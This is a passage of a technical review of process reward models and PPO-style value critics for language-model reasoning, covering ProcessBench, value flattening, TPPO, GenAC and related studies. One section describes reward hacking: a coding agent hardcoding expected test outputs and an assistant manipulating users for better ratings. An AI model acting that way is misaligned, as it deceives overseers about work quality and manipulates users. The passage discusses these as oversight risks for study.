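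Larger completers also produced labels closer to the human ones, and a completer that had never trained on the questions produced much worse labels. We would expect this if the labels measure a particular model's chance of reaching the correct answer from a given step.

The method worked well for choosing answers. When Llama 2 70B wrote 256 solutions to each MATH problem, the method picked a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model. It also did better than a model trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attributed this to their larger data set and to the difference between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and those of the models they tested. These results don't show whether the method could tell a valid step from an invalid one.

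### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, using 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. People with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first error in each solution or confirmed that it had none, and the tested model must give the same answer. The model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so it can't score well by flagging every solution or none.

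The Qwen team sampled equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, which let them count how often a solution with a right answer contained a flawed step. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two are collections of olympiad-level problems. These rates describe open models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models may make fewer such errors. Still, they show that a right answer can become much weaker evidence of sound reasoning as problems get harder.

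Much of the same team then compared sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from sampled continuations, from a language model acting as judge, and from people. They tested each version on ProcessBench and on how well it chose the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

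| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Right answers, best of eight | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

On the new data and PRM800K, the two tests, choosing answers and finding errors, rank the labels in opposite orders. The differences in choosing answers are small, and a majority vote did better than all four models, with 66.2%. The differences in finding errors are large. They make sense if continuations measure value, which is suited to predicting a right answer but not to locating a mistake.

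The difficulty of the problems also matters. On GSM8K, the model trained on the new continuation labels beat the one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On Omni-MATH, its F1 fell to 19.8, against 44.3 for the model trained on human labels. It found the first error in only 12% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and reported an error in 46% of the sound ones. Such false alarms are to be expected when a low value counts as a sign of error, because even sound prefixes have low values on hard problems.

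Zhang and colleagues also tested models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a flawed step. On average across the four problem sets, the original Math-Shepherd model located the error in 13.9% of them and the model trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Their own 7-billion-parameter model reached 53.9%. The team trained it only on solutions where sampled continuations and a judge model agreed about the first error. The judge can reject a bad step that happens to lead to right answers, which continuations alone can't do.

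The distinction affects how step scores should be combined into one score for a whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given the steps before it, multiplying them gives the probability that the whole solution is valid. Multiplying values makes no sense, because each value already takes the whole prefix into account. A correct solution with values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would get about 0.32, because the lower early values would still count against it. In the Qwen team's tests, the last score worked best for models trained on continuations, while products and minimums worked better for those trained on judgements by people or by a language model.

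### Errors that a solution repairs

A limitation of the first-error task is that it doesn't account for later corrections. In the divisibility example, the false total of 75 remains the first error even after the model withdraws it, though the solution may by then be sound.

In September 2026, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, proposed a model that tracks whether a solution currently contains an unresolved error. For each step it predicts a break probability, the chance that the step spoils a valid solution, and a repair probability, the chance that it mends an invalid one. If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the new probability is

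p · (1 − break) + (1 − p) · repair

Suppose p is 0.98 after the good setup. A false claim with a break probability of 0.95 lowers p to 0.05. A withdrawal with a repair probability of 0.90 and no risk of a new error then raises p to about 0.90. The value of the same prefix was only 0.60, because the policy still had to finish the problem.

This structure lets the model learn from both step labels, which set the probability at particular points, and the outcome label, which sets it at the end. Because the final probability depends on every earlier break and repair, training on the outcome label also adjusts the earlier predictions.

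| Training labels | Right answers when choosing among samples | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Outcomes alone were almost enough for choosing answers, but adding step labels raised the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points, from 56.2 to 65.8. Still, 56.2 is high for a model that never saw a step label. The outcome-trained scores of Gao and colleagues, described earlier, reached 45.6 with a model twice the size. The two results aren't fully comparable, and Gan and colleagues had the advantage of outcome data that a judge model had filtered to remove cases in which the answer and the reasoning disagreed. Their result suggests that outcomes can teach a model a good deal about errors if the data is clean and the model has a built-in notion of breaking and repairing. When they stopped the outcome signal from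 adjusting earlier steps, the score fell from 65.8 to 61.8.

### Scoring correctness and prospects separately

If validity and value are different quantities, a model could predict both. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces BiRM, a language model with two added outputs. One is trained to predict whether each step is correct, using labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The other is trained to predict the chance of eventual success, using sampled continuations. The idea comes from A*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left. BiRM similarly adds its two scores, with a chosen weight on the second.

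A preliminary test supports separating correctness from value. On PRMBench, another benchmark of step errors, a correctness model detected errors better in the early steps, and a value model did better in the later ones. This may be because a policy has many chances to repair an early error, so the value barely falls, but little room to recover from a late one. BiRM outperformed both models throughout.

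BiRM also chose better answers. When choosing among 512 solutions to each MATH problem by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it picked a correct one for 63.4% of problems, compared with 58.4% for the correctness model alone and 59.4% for an outcome reward model. Its gain over the correctness model averaged only 2.0 points across three benchmarks and several sample sizes, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.6 points across three base models. With plain outcome labels in place of the sampled continuations, BiRM scored 61.1% on the MATH test, so it kept most of its gain over the correctness model without the compute-heavy sampling.

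These results show that the two scores contain different information. They are weaker evidence that BiRM has cleanly separated correctness from prospects, because combining any two imperfect scores trained on different labels can cancel some of their errors. Chen and colleagues also add the two scores together, which hides cases where they disagree. With equal weights, a step with 0.2 for correctness and 0.9 for prospects gets the same total as one with 0.6 and 0.5.

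### Steps that pass for bad reasons

For someone overseeing a model, a step with poor reasoning and excellent prospects is the one most worth seeing. A critic's labels record only whether a response passed a check, and some ways of passing are undesirable. Take a coding agent whose program has to pass ten tests. If it decides to write a program that simply returns the ten expected outputs, it will almost certainly pass, so the value after that decision is close to 1. An honest attempt at a difficult algorithm might have a value of 0.4. A perfectly accurate critic would therefore favour the cheat, and more training data would only make it more confident. (A policy can also learn to exploit a critic's mistakes when the critic serves as its reward, but here the critic has made no mistake.)

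A high score is probably a less reliable sign of a correct step in other fields than in mathematics with checkable answers. Uesato and colleagues expect good outcomes and sound reasoning to coincide more often in mathematics than in fields where bad behaviour may improve the result. For instance, an assistant that learns from user ratings might raise its ratings by manipulating users.

Labels from sampled continuations have the same weakness, even when the model trained on them is called a process reward model. Every continuation after the coding agent's decision to cheat passes the tests, so the decision gets a perfect label. Someone or something has to judge the step itself to mark it as bad. Lightman and colleagues consider this kind of supervision safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

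Judging steps also has limits. The ProcessBench annotators had the reference solutions, yet the team still discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8%. As Uesato and colleagues point out, written steps also may not match the computation that produced them, so valid steps don't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

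## How well trained critics track a solution as it unfolds

Exact values would show where a solution became more or less likely to succeed, but not whether a given step is valid. Trained critics only estimate these values, and the standard PPO critic does so in a single pass, without generating any reasoning or sampling continuations.

### Comparing scores with sampled continuations

Researchers test a critic by comparing its scores with Monte Carlo estimates at several points in a response. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this for DeepSeekMath 7B's solutions to MATH problems, using 256 continuations after each step, which gives each estimate a standard error of at most about 0.03. Scores within 0.05 of the estimate counted as correct, and their share rose to about 65% during training.

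They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest score to the best of them. Guessing would succeed one time in five, and for most of training the critic did little better. The test is hard because most steps barely change the odds of success and the five candidates often have similar values. Still, a critic that guides a search has to make this kind of choice.

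The same critics looked much better on explained variance, a common training statistic. It is defined as 1 − Var(R − v)/Var(R), where R is the outcome and v is the critic's score. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant score, and these critics reached 0.7 to 0.9. But a critic can do fairly well on this measure without following the reasoning at all. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the critic scores every prefix with the solve rate of its problem, 0.9 or 0.1. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the critic's errors have a variance of 0.09, so the explained variance is 0.64.

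Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found that PPO critics give a partial solution nearly the same score as the policy's average result on that problem. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic on its responses, and compared the critic's scores with Monte Carlo estimates at about 5,000 points in solutions to about 1,000 problems. They also tested a baseline that gives every partial solution the average result of 40 responses to its problem, as GRPO in effect does. The baseline differed from the Monte Carlo estimates by 0.164 on average. The critic differed by 0.161 on data it hadn't trained on and 0.152 on data it had.

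The critic had learned to judge difficulty from the text well enough to match an average that requires 40 graded responses to the same problem. But it added very little about how a particular attempt was going. In a second test, with a 3-billion-parameter policy and problems from five areas including science and programming, the critic was more accurate than a single sampled continuation but less accurate than the average of two.

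### Hard problems and failing attempts

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged.

The critic in the example above, which only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, has an AUC of 0.90. In 81% of the pairs, the correct response comes from an easy problem and the incorrect one from a hard problem. In another 18%, both responses come from equally hard problems and get the same score. When only attempts at the same problem are compared, every pair is a tie and the AUC falls to 0.5.

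In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues calculated both versions for a critic trained on about 563,000 graded responses. They took eight responses by a 4-billion-parameter model to each of 128 mathematics problems, cut them off at increasing lengths, and tested how well the critic's score at each cut predicted whether the full response was correct. Only 46 of the problems had both correct and incorrect responses, so the second version uses only those.

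| Tokens seen | AUC, all problems | AUC, same problem | Score variance due to the problem | Responses already finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% | 0.4% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% | 14.1% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 92.4% | 39.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% | 61.5% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 90.4% | 76.2% |

After 256 tokens, the critic's scores for different attempts at the same problem were almost identical. The AUC of 0.958 therefore comes almost entirely from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. The critic begins to separate good attempts from bad ones only after a thousand tokens or more.

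By 4,096 tokens, most responses had finished, so the critic's input included their answers. Among the responses still being generated, the AUC was about the same, 0.844, though only 30 problems remained for the comparison. Responses that reach the length limit also make the ranking easier, because they are rarely correct. Across ten versions of the policy, the same critic's AUC within problems was 0.84 for all responses and 0.75 for finished ones.

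The near-chance result at 256 tokens is harder to interpret. A solution may begin by restating the problem, and at that point all the attempts may be equally promising, in which case even a perfect critic would have an AUC of about 0.5. The study compared the scores with final results and took no Monte Carlo estimates at the cuts, so it can't show whether the critic was poor or the opening was uninformative.

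A critic's ranking of attempts can improve even as its errors grow, so the results in *VinePPO*, where the critic's errors grew as the reasoning progressed, don't necessarily conflict with better ranking. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect the errors grew because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. Suppose two attempts both start with a value of 0.5, and near the end one has a value of 0.95 and the other 0.05. A critic that scores both at 0.5 and later moves them to 0.6 and 0.4 ranks them correctly at the end, but it understates how much their values changed, so its error on each rises from 0 to 0.35.

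### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this understatement "value flattening". They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on competition-style mathematics problems and examined each of 64 responses at 20 evenly spaced points, the last at the end of the response. From each earlier point they sampled at least 128 continuations, and up to 256 if the estimate was still too uncertain.

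The Monte Carlo estimates rose and fell widely between neighbouring points, while the critic's scores barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. More training didn't help the critic track these changes. It got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but a shrinking share of the variation in its scores occurred within individual responses.

The group found the same pattern in FrozenLake, a simulated maze where a program tries to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so each square's value is the probability of getting there from that square. As the researchers enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the critic's scores became smoother and less accurate, so flattening also occurs outside text. Size itself may not be the cause, because the critic probably also trained less on each square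 of a larger maze.

The group offers two explanations. The first comes from rewriting the critic's loss. For a response with T positions, scores v₁ to v_T, average score v̄ and outcome R,

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The first term on the right measures how far the average score is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the scores within the response, so any rise or fall adds to the loss. In the divisibility example, the true values before the finish are 0.50, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.60, and the solution ends correctly. They give a loss of 0.351, of which 0.062 comes from the variance. Scoring every position at their average, 0.4625, would lower the loss to 0.289.

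However, the equation is an identity, and the best-fitting score over many responses is still the success rate. Once the critic recognises the false claim in its different wordings, the true value of 0.05 therefore fits best after it. Until then, lowering the score in one place adds to the loss without reliably reducing it elsewhere. The variance term thus explains why a critic that has learned too little tends to give scores that are too flat, but a critic with enough data and a good representation could overcome this.

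The second explanation is that neighbouring positions provide nearly the same training signal. Their prefixes differ by one token, so the network represents them almost identically. Each position's update to the output layer is proportional to its error times its representation, and all positions in a response share the same outcome. The researchers found that updates from nearby positions pointed in similar directions throughout training, while updates from positions farther apart were less similar. An 8,000-token response therefore provides much less information than 8,000 separate examples, and training tends to move the scores of a whole passage together.

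The policy's representations may contain some of the missing information. Chen and colleagues' Hista method estimates a prefix's value by averaging the results of attempts that reached a similar state, as measured by the policy's internal representations. On general mathematics problems, its error was 0.145, compared with 0.187 for the PPO critic and 0.208 for the problem average. Hista trains no critic, so at least part of the flattening seems to come from how critics learn.

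The proposed remedy, SP³O (Sparse Proximal Policy Optimization), trains the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth, at 95%. The critic still scores every position, and the policy's training is unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks and six tests of other kinds of reasoning.

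| Model and test | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, other reasoning | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, other reasoning | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

The improvement over PPO is large for the smaller model, where PPO did worse than GRPO, and about two points for the larger one. The critic's squared error in tracking changes within a response also fell, by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The critic trained at those positions, so these figures alone don't show that it improved between them. In six plotted examples, its error was lower over the response as a whole, which suggests that it improved there too.

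The reason the remedy works is less clear. Training at three, four or eight positions gave good results, while 16 and 64 positions did little better than ordinary PPO. But three random positions gave an accuracy of 36.59, slightly below PPO's 37.60, whereas fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave 44.65. Neither explanation predicts this failure. If the random positions are redrawn for each response, the loss at those positions equals the full loss on average, so the critic is trained on the same objective with more noise. Three random positions among thousands of tokens are also usually far apart, which should avoid most of the duplicate updates.

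Training near the end of the response also helps. Without the extra position at 95%, accuracy fell from 45.57 to 44.10, and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.12% to 18.33%. The experiments support training at a few fixed positions, including late in the response, but they don't establish which property of those positions accounts for the improvement.

### A critic that adds up changes

*TPPO* tests whether the critic's score moves in the right direction. In one solution, the model correctly writes that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then wrongly claims that x = 0 is the only solution. After that claim, the Monte Carlo estimate falls by 0.992, while the PPO critic's score rises by 0.036.

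The researchers tested this systematically on 64 training problems. At each of five stages of training, the 8-billion-parameter policy wrote eight responses to each problem. The researchers estimated the value at nine points in each response, using 128 continuations per point. The critic's score moved in the same direction as the estimate 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last.

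Noise in the estimates accounts for part of this poor result. When values are near 0.5, a measured change has a standard error of about 0.06, so a true rise of 0.03 would look like a fall about three times in ten. Even a perfect critic would therefore score well below 100%, but this noise can't push the result below 50%. Another possible cause is response length, since the critic in *Unlocking the Critic* gave longer responses lower scores even when the problem and the outcome were the same. If scores fall as the text grows, they would move the wrong way in every solution that is going well, although *TPPO* doesn't test this.

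The *TPPO* critic relies on the additive log-odds described earlier and sums one learned number f per token:

v_t = σ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_t)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns log-odds into a probability. The first number sets the starting value, and each later number adjusts it. The critic is trained on final outcomes with cross-entropy, without separate targets for the individual numbers. Each number affects the score at its own position and every later one, so its training signal is the sum of the errors at those positions.

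To isolate the effect of this design, the researchers froze the policy and trained three critics. The table shows how often each critic correctly predicted the direction of change, first for all nonzero measured changes and then for those larger than one standard error.

| Critic | All nonzero changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
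| Cumulative, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

With the same loss, the cumulative design added 2.0 points on all changes and 2.8 on the larger ones, but it was still only slightly better than chance.

A possible reason is that the critic's raw numbers vary little after the first, with a standard deviation of only 0.0021. Twenty numbers of that size with the same sign would change the log-odds by about 0.04, while the false claim in the divisibility example requires a change of −3.79. If these statistics are typical, the critic's score changes gradually and seldom reflects a sudden mistake. The first number is about −0.03 and hardly varies, so every problem starts at a value of about 0.49, whatever its difficulty. The learned numbers therefore aren't the true effects of the tokens, and the paper acknowledges that its derivation doesn't guarantee they would be.

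The policy still improved substantially. With eight training responses per problem, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6 with PPO to 41.6 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.5 to 45.9 for Qwen3-8B-Base, gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points. GRPO reached 35.4 and 38.5 for the same two models. With a single response per problem, the 8B model gained 7.5 points and Qwen3-4B, which had already had further training, gained 10.1.

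Scores also improved on other models and tasks, with some qualifications. A small Llama model improved from 16.3 to 19.9, barely ahead of GRPO's 19.0. On five coding benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B gained 7.0 points on average over PPO. The largest gain, from 57.6 to 73.1 on LiveCodeBench, is partly due to a poor PPO run, which left the model below its starting score of 61.9.

The full method's performance depends on both the cumulative design of its critic and its cross-entropy loss. In ablations, a standard critic with cross-entropy produced a better policy than ordinary PPO but a worse one than the full method. A cumulative critic with squared error deteriorated early and stayed far behind. A version with a separate output for the starting value was less stable.

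### Why the policy gained more than the tracking

The critic is right about the direction of change two or three points more often, yet it improves the policy by 8.4 points. These figures measure different things and needn't be similar, but the gap suggests that better tracking doesn't fully explain the improvement.

Part of the answer is how PPO used the critic. *Le Critique* (2026) distinguishes between using a critic as a baseline, which reduces the noise in policy updates, and using it as a source of targets for bootstrapping. The main *TPPO* experiments used the critic only as a baseline. Each token's credit was the final outcome minus the critic's score for the prefix, R − v. An error in v shifts the credit for every possible next token by the same amount, so on average it doesn't change which tokens the training favours. Li, Yan and colleagues prove this and add that such errors still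 make the update noisier when the batch of responses is limited. The errors can also change which tokens are affected by PPO's limit on policy changes.

Mispredicting whether the value rises or falls between two neighbouring positions is therefore less harmful than it might seem, because those tokens aren't alternatives to each other. It matters more in this setting that the scores are close to the true values overall. On AIME problems, the cumulative critic had a smaller average error than the PPO critic at every position tested, and the policy's updates were smaller. Results for the standard critic trained with cross-entropy also support this, because it improved the policy even though it predicted directions no better than the squared-error version in the fixed-policy test.

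Small advantages can also accumulate, because a slightly better update produces a better policy, which then generates the responses for the next update. A test with a frozen policy doesn't capture this effect. When the policy and critic trained together, the cumulative critic's lead over the PPO critic in predicting directions grew from zero at the first checkpoint to between 3.9 and 6.8 points at the later ones, mostly because the PPO critic got worse.

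*TPPO* emphasises more accurate credit. It checks how often R − v keeps the same sign when v is replaced with a Monte Carlo estimate, and reports agreement 15 to 20 points higher than with PPO at the last four checkpoints. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cumulative critic's score v always lies between 0 and 1, so R − v is always positive for a correct response and negative for an incorrect one. The Monte Carlo version has the same sign unless all the continuations end the way the original response did, in which case it is zero and counts as a disagreement. For this critic, the measure therefore only records how often the outcome was still open, which depends on the policy that wrote the response.

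We can check how much this matters from the paper's counts. Each critic judged its own policy's responses. The estimate doesn't change between two neighbouring points if the outcome is already settled at both, so the share of intervals with a measured change roughly indicates how often the outcome was still open.

| Policy updates | Intervals with a change, PPO | Intervals with a change, *TPPO* | Difference | Reported gain in sign agreement |
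|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5% | 69.4% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 58.7% | 72.5% | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 53.4% | 68.2% | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 47.5% | 67.3% | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 48.6% | 67.6% | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The last two columns nearly match, so most of the apparent improvement in credit arises because PPO's responses were more often already decided. The small remainder could come from PPO scores above 1 or below 0, which reverse the sign of the credit.

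The same counts suggest another reason for the large gain. Under PPO, outcomes became settled earlier and earlier in the response, while under *TPPO* they stayed open about as often as before. The randomness of the policy's word choices also declined more slowly under *TPPO*. A policy that keeps trying different continuations has more to learn from, so the cumulative critic may have helped mainly by keeping the policy from settling too soon. The two changes occurred together, but the data don't establish which caused the other.

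The size of the gain also depends on the PPO run used for comparison. In the value-flattening study, ordinary PPO started from the same Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged 48.5 on a nearly identical set of seven benchmarks, higher than *TPPO*'s 45.9. The training problems differed, but the evaluations seem comparable because the untrained model scored almost the same in both studies (23.6 and 23.1). The two ordinary PPO runs differ by 11 points, which is more than the gain from either new critic. Some of *TPPO*'s 8.4-point gain may therefore come from correcting a weak baseline that a different set-up would also have avoided.

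The results are consistent with the critic having made updates less noisy and kept a fragile training run from deteriorating, partly because it tracked solutions slightly better. They don't show that the policy learned from accurate judgements of individual steps.

Tracking matters more when training relies on bootstrapping. At the extreme, the credit for a passage is the change in the critic's score across it, so if the score moves in the wrong direction, training rewards the wrong passage. *TPPO* also outperformed PPO in this setting, after 200 steps of training the critic alone. In *Trust the Critic More*, the policy writes a short continuation from an earlier prefix, and the critic's score at the end of that continuation replaces the final reward. Errors in that score directly affect the policy's training, so the method trains its critic on the average result of several continuations,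 which is less noisy than a single outcome.

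## Critics that reason, see the answer or sample continuations

A standard critic scores a prefix in a single pass, and its scores often vary too little. Training at fewer positions and the cumulative design in *TPPO* changed how the critic learns, but it still scored the prefix in one pass with no other information. Other researchers have added computation or information by letting the critic write out its reasoning before scoring, showing it a known answer, or replacing it with freshly sampled continuations.

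### The case against a single pass

*Bringing Value Models Back* argues that a single pass may be too little computation to work out a value. It draws on complexity theory, which groups problems into classes by the computation they require. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, and those steps may have to happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows, so most of the work has to happen in parallel. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in P lie outside TC⁰.

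A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. Earlier work proved that a single pass through one, at limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Other work constructed decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as any problem in P. If TC⁰ and P differ, no standard critic can represent those values for inputs of every length. A model that writes before it answers is not bound by this limit, because each token it writes feeds into another pass. In the divisibility example, a standard critic has to detect the double counting in a single pass, while a critic that writes can recompute 45 + 30 − 15 = 60 and compare the result with the claimed 75.

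The theory applies only loosely to ordinary reasoning. It concerns specially constructed problems, and nobody has shown that a language model's chance of solving a competition problem is equally hard to compute. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas a large enough network could in principle represent the values for inputs up to any fixed length. Finally, the theory allows the written reasoning to grow with the problem, but the critics in the paper write about 300 tokens on average and at most 1,024, a gap the paper acknowledges.

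The theory suggests that making a standard critic larger should improve it little, since it still makes a single pass. To test this, the researchers froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained standard critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its responses, repeating each training run with ten random seeds. They compared the critics' scores with Monte Carlo estimates, each based on 16 continuations, at 14,190 points in solutions to 1,024 problems. The standard critics' average error was about the same at every size and varied sharply between seeds. Critics that reasoned before scoring had lower errors at every size, improved steadily as they grew, and varied much less between seeds.

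The lack of improvement with size fits the theory, but the variation between seeds indicates that unreliable training causes at least part of the standard critic's error. If a single pass couldn't represent the values, all ten runs at a given size should do about equally badly. But some runs do much better than others with the same network, so the network can represent better scores than the worse runs found.

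### Training a critic to reason

The paper's method, GenAC (Generative Actor-Critic), cuts each response into segments that average about 120 tokens. At each cut, the critic reads the problem and the solution so far, writes its reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by ten to give the value.

The prompt also gives the policy's size and a running average of its success rate, for example 8 billion parameters and 29%. It then instructs the critic to infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution and look for progress, errors or confusion before estimating the chance of success.

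Training starts with imitation. GPT-5 writes reasoning for about 12,800 partial solutions, and the critic learns to produce similar text. The critic then trains by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 graded responses from the frozen policy. For a score v and an outcome R, it receives the reward

1 − (R − v)²

or zero if its text contains no readable score. The formula is 1 minus the squared error, so, as with a standard critic, the best score on average is the true value. Finally, the critic and the policy train together, which lets the critic follow the policy as it changes.

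The table gives the squared error against the Monte Carlo estimates, with and without the description of the policy.

| Critic | With description | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitation | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5 did much worse than the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. The paper attributes this to GPT-5's insufficient knowledge of the policy. GPT-5 may recognise that a solution is on the right track, but it has no record of how often the policy finishes from there. Giving GPT-5 the description of the policy lowered its error from 0.164 to 0.129, which supports the explanation but closes only part of the gap. The comparison doesn't isolate knowledge of the policy, because reinforcement learning also trains a critic to use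 the scale from 0 to 10.

A critic trained without imitation had an error of 0.056, compared with 0.051 for the full procedure, though the length of its reasoning fluctuated more. Most of the accuracy therefore came from graded outcomes, which a standard critic also uses.

### Better rankings and a small gain in training

On the same data, the standard critic's error was 0.067, so reasoning lowered it by 20%. Reasoning helped more on problems unlike the training data, where the error fell from 0.052 to 0.025 on AIME 2024 and from 0.058 to 0.030 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

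The researchers also sampled 32 continuations from each of several candidate segments to identify the best one, and tested whether each critic gave that segment its highest score.

| Candidates | Chance | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

With eight candidates, the reasoning critic found the best one a third of the time and the standard critic a fifth of the time. Both figures probably understate the critics' ability, because estimates from 32 continuations have a standard error of up to 0.09, and when candidates are close in value, the one labelled best may not be the best. A search that relied on the reasoning critic would still often miss the top candidate.

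In full training runs from Qwen3-8B-Base, GenAC averaged 51.90% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.39% for PPO with a pretrained standard critic and 50.22% for GRPO. Most of GenAC's lead over PPO came from two small tests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). On the other four, the differences ranged from −0.06 to 0.66 points.

Two more runs of each baseline narrowed the lead. PPO averaged 50.85% over three runs, with a best of 51.23%, so GenAC's single run was 1.05 points above PPO's mean and 0.67 above its best run. The paper concludes that GenAC is clearly separated from the baselines, despite having only one GenAC run, yet it treats the 0.89-point gap between PPO's mean and GRPO's as minor. The evidence that reasoning makes critics more accurate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it produces a better policy.

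The paper estimates that GenAC takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO. It counts 2 units per parameter for reading or generating a token and 6 for training on it. GRPO generates each response token, reads it once more and trains on it, for 10 units. PPO adds a critic of equal size, which takes 8 units for reading and training, for a total of 18. GenAC's critic writes 300 tokens for every 120 that the policy writes, or 2.5 per response token. It also reads the response token, so it processes 3.5 tokens in all. This adds 8 × 3.5 = 28 units to GRPO's 10, for a total of 38.

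### Showing the critic a known answer

A reasoning critic spends much of its effort working out what a correct solution looks like, but during training this is often already known. *Le Critique*, from researchers at Mistral AI, gives the critic this information and hides it from the policy. The researchers call the resulting critic a privileged value function. The policy never depends on the hidden answer, so it can work without it after training.

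It may seem that this would teach the policy to rely on facts it doesn't have, but under one condition it doesn't change what the policy learns on average. PPO can credit a token with R − b, the outcome minus the critic's score for the prefix before it. An update moves the policy's parameters in the direction that makes the token more likely, written ∇ ln π(a | s), multiplied by this credit. Averaged over all tokens a that could come next, the contribution of b is

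Σ π(a | s) · b · ∇ ln π(a | s) = b · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Taking b out of the sum requires b to be the same whichever token comes next. The critic may therefore use any information that is independent of the next token, given the prefix. This includes a fixed reference solution and other responses to the same problem, together with their grades, but not the rest of the response being scored or its grade.

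In the divisibility example, the good opening leads to success 70% of the time and the clumsy one 30%. A critic given the correct answer, 30, might score the bare problem at 0.50 or, if it is inaccurate, at 0.60. The average credits for the two openings are then 0.20 and −0.20, or 0.10 and −0.30, so the good opening leads by 0.40 in both cases. But a critic given each response's grade could predict R exactly, which would make every credit zero and leave the policy nothing to learn from.

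The guarantee doesn't extend to bootstrapping, where errors in the critic's later predictions can bias the update.

*Le Critique* tested the idea on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The critic received the correct answer in Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, and the completed grid in Sudoku, where the policy fills one cell per turn. In CodeIO, where the policy predicts the inputs or outputs of programs, the critic received three other responses and their grades.

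The privileged critic produced the highest reward in all four experiments. In the three that sampled groups of responses, it beat both an ordinary critic and the group average. In the fourth, Reasoning Gym without groups, it beat an ordinary critic. The gain was largest in Sudoku and small in Reasoning Gym with groups of eight. In CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average. These are training rewards averaged over two or three seeds, so they don't show how well the policies would do on new tasks.

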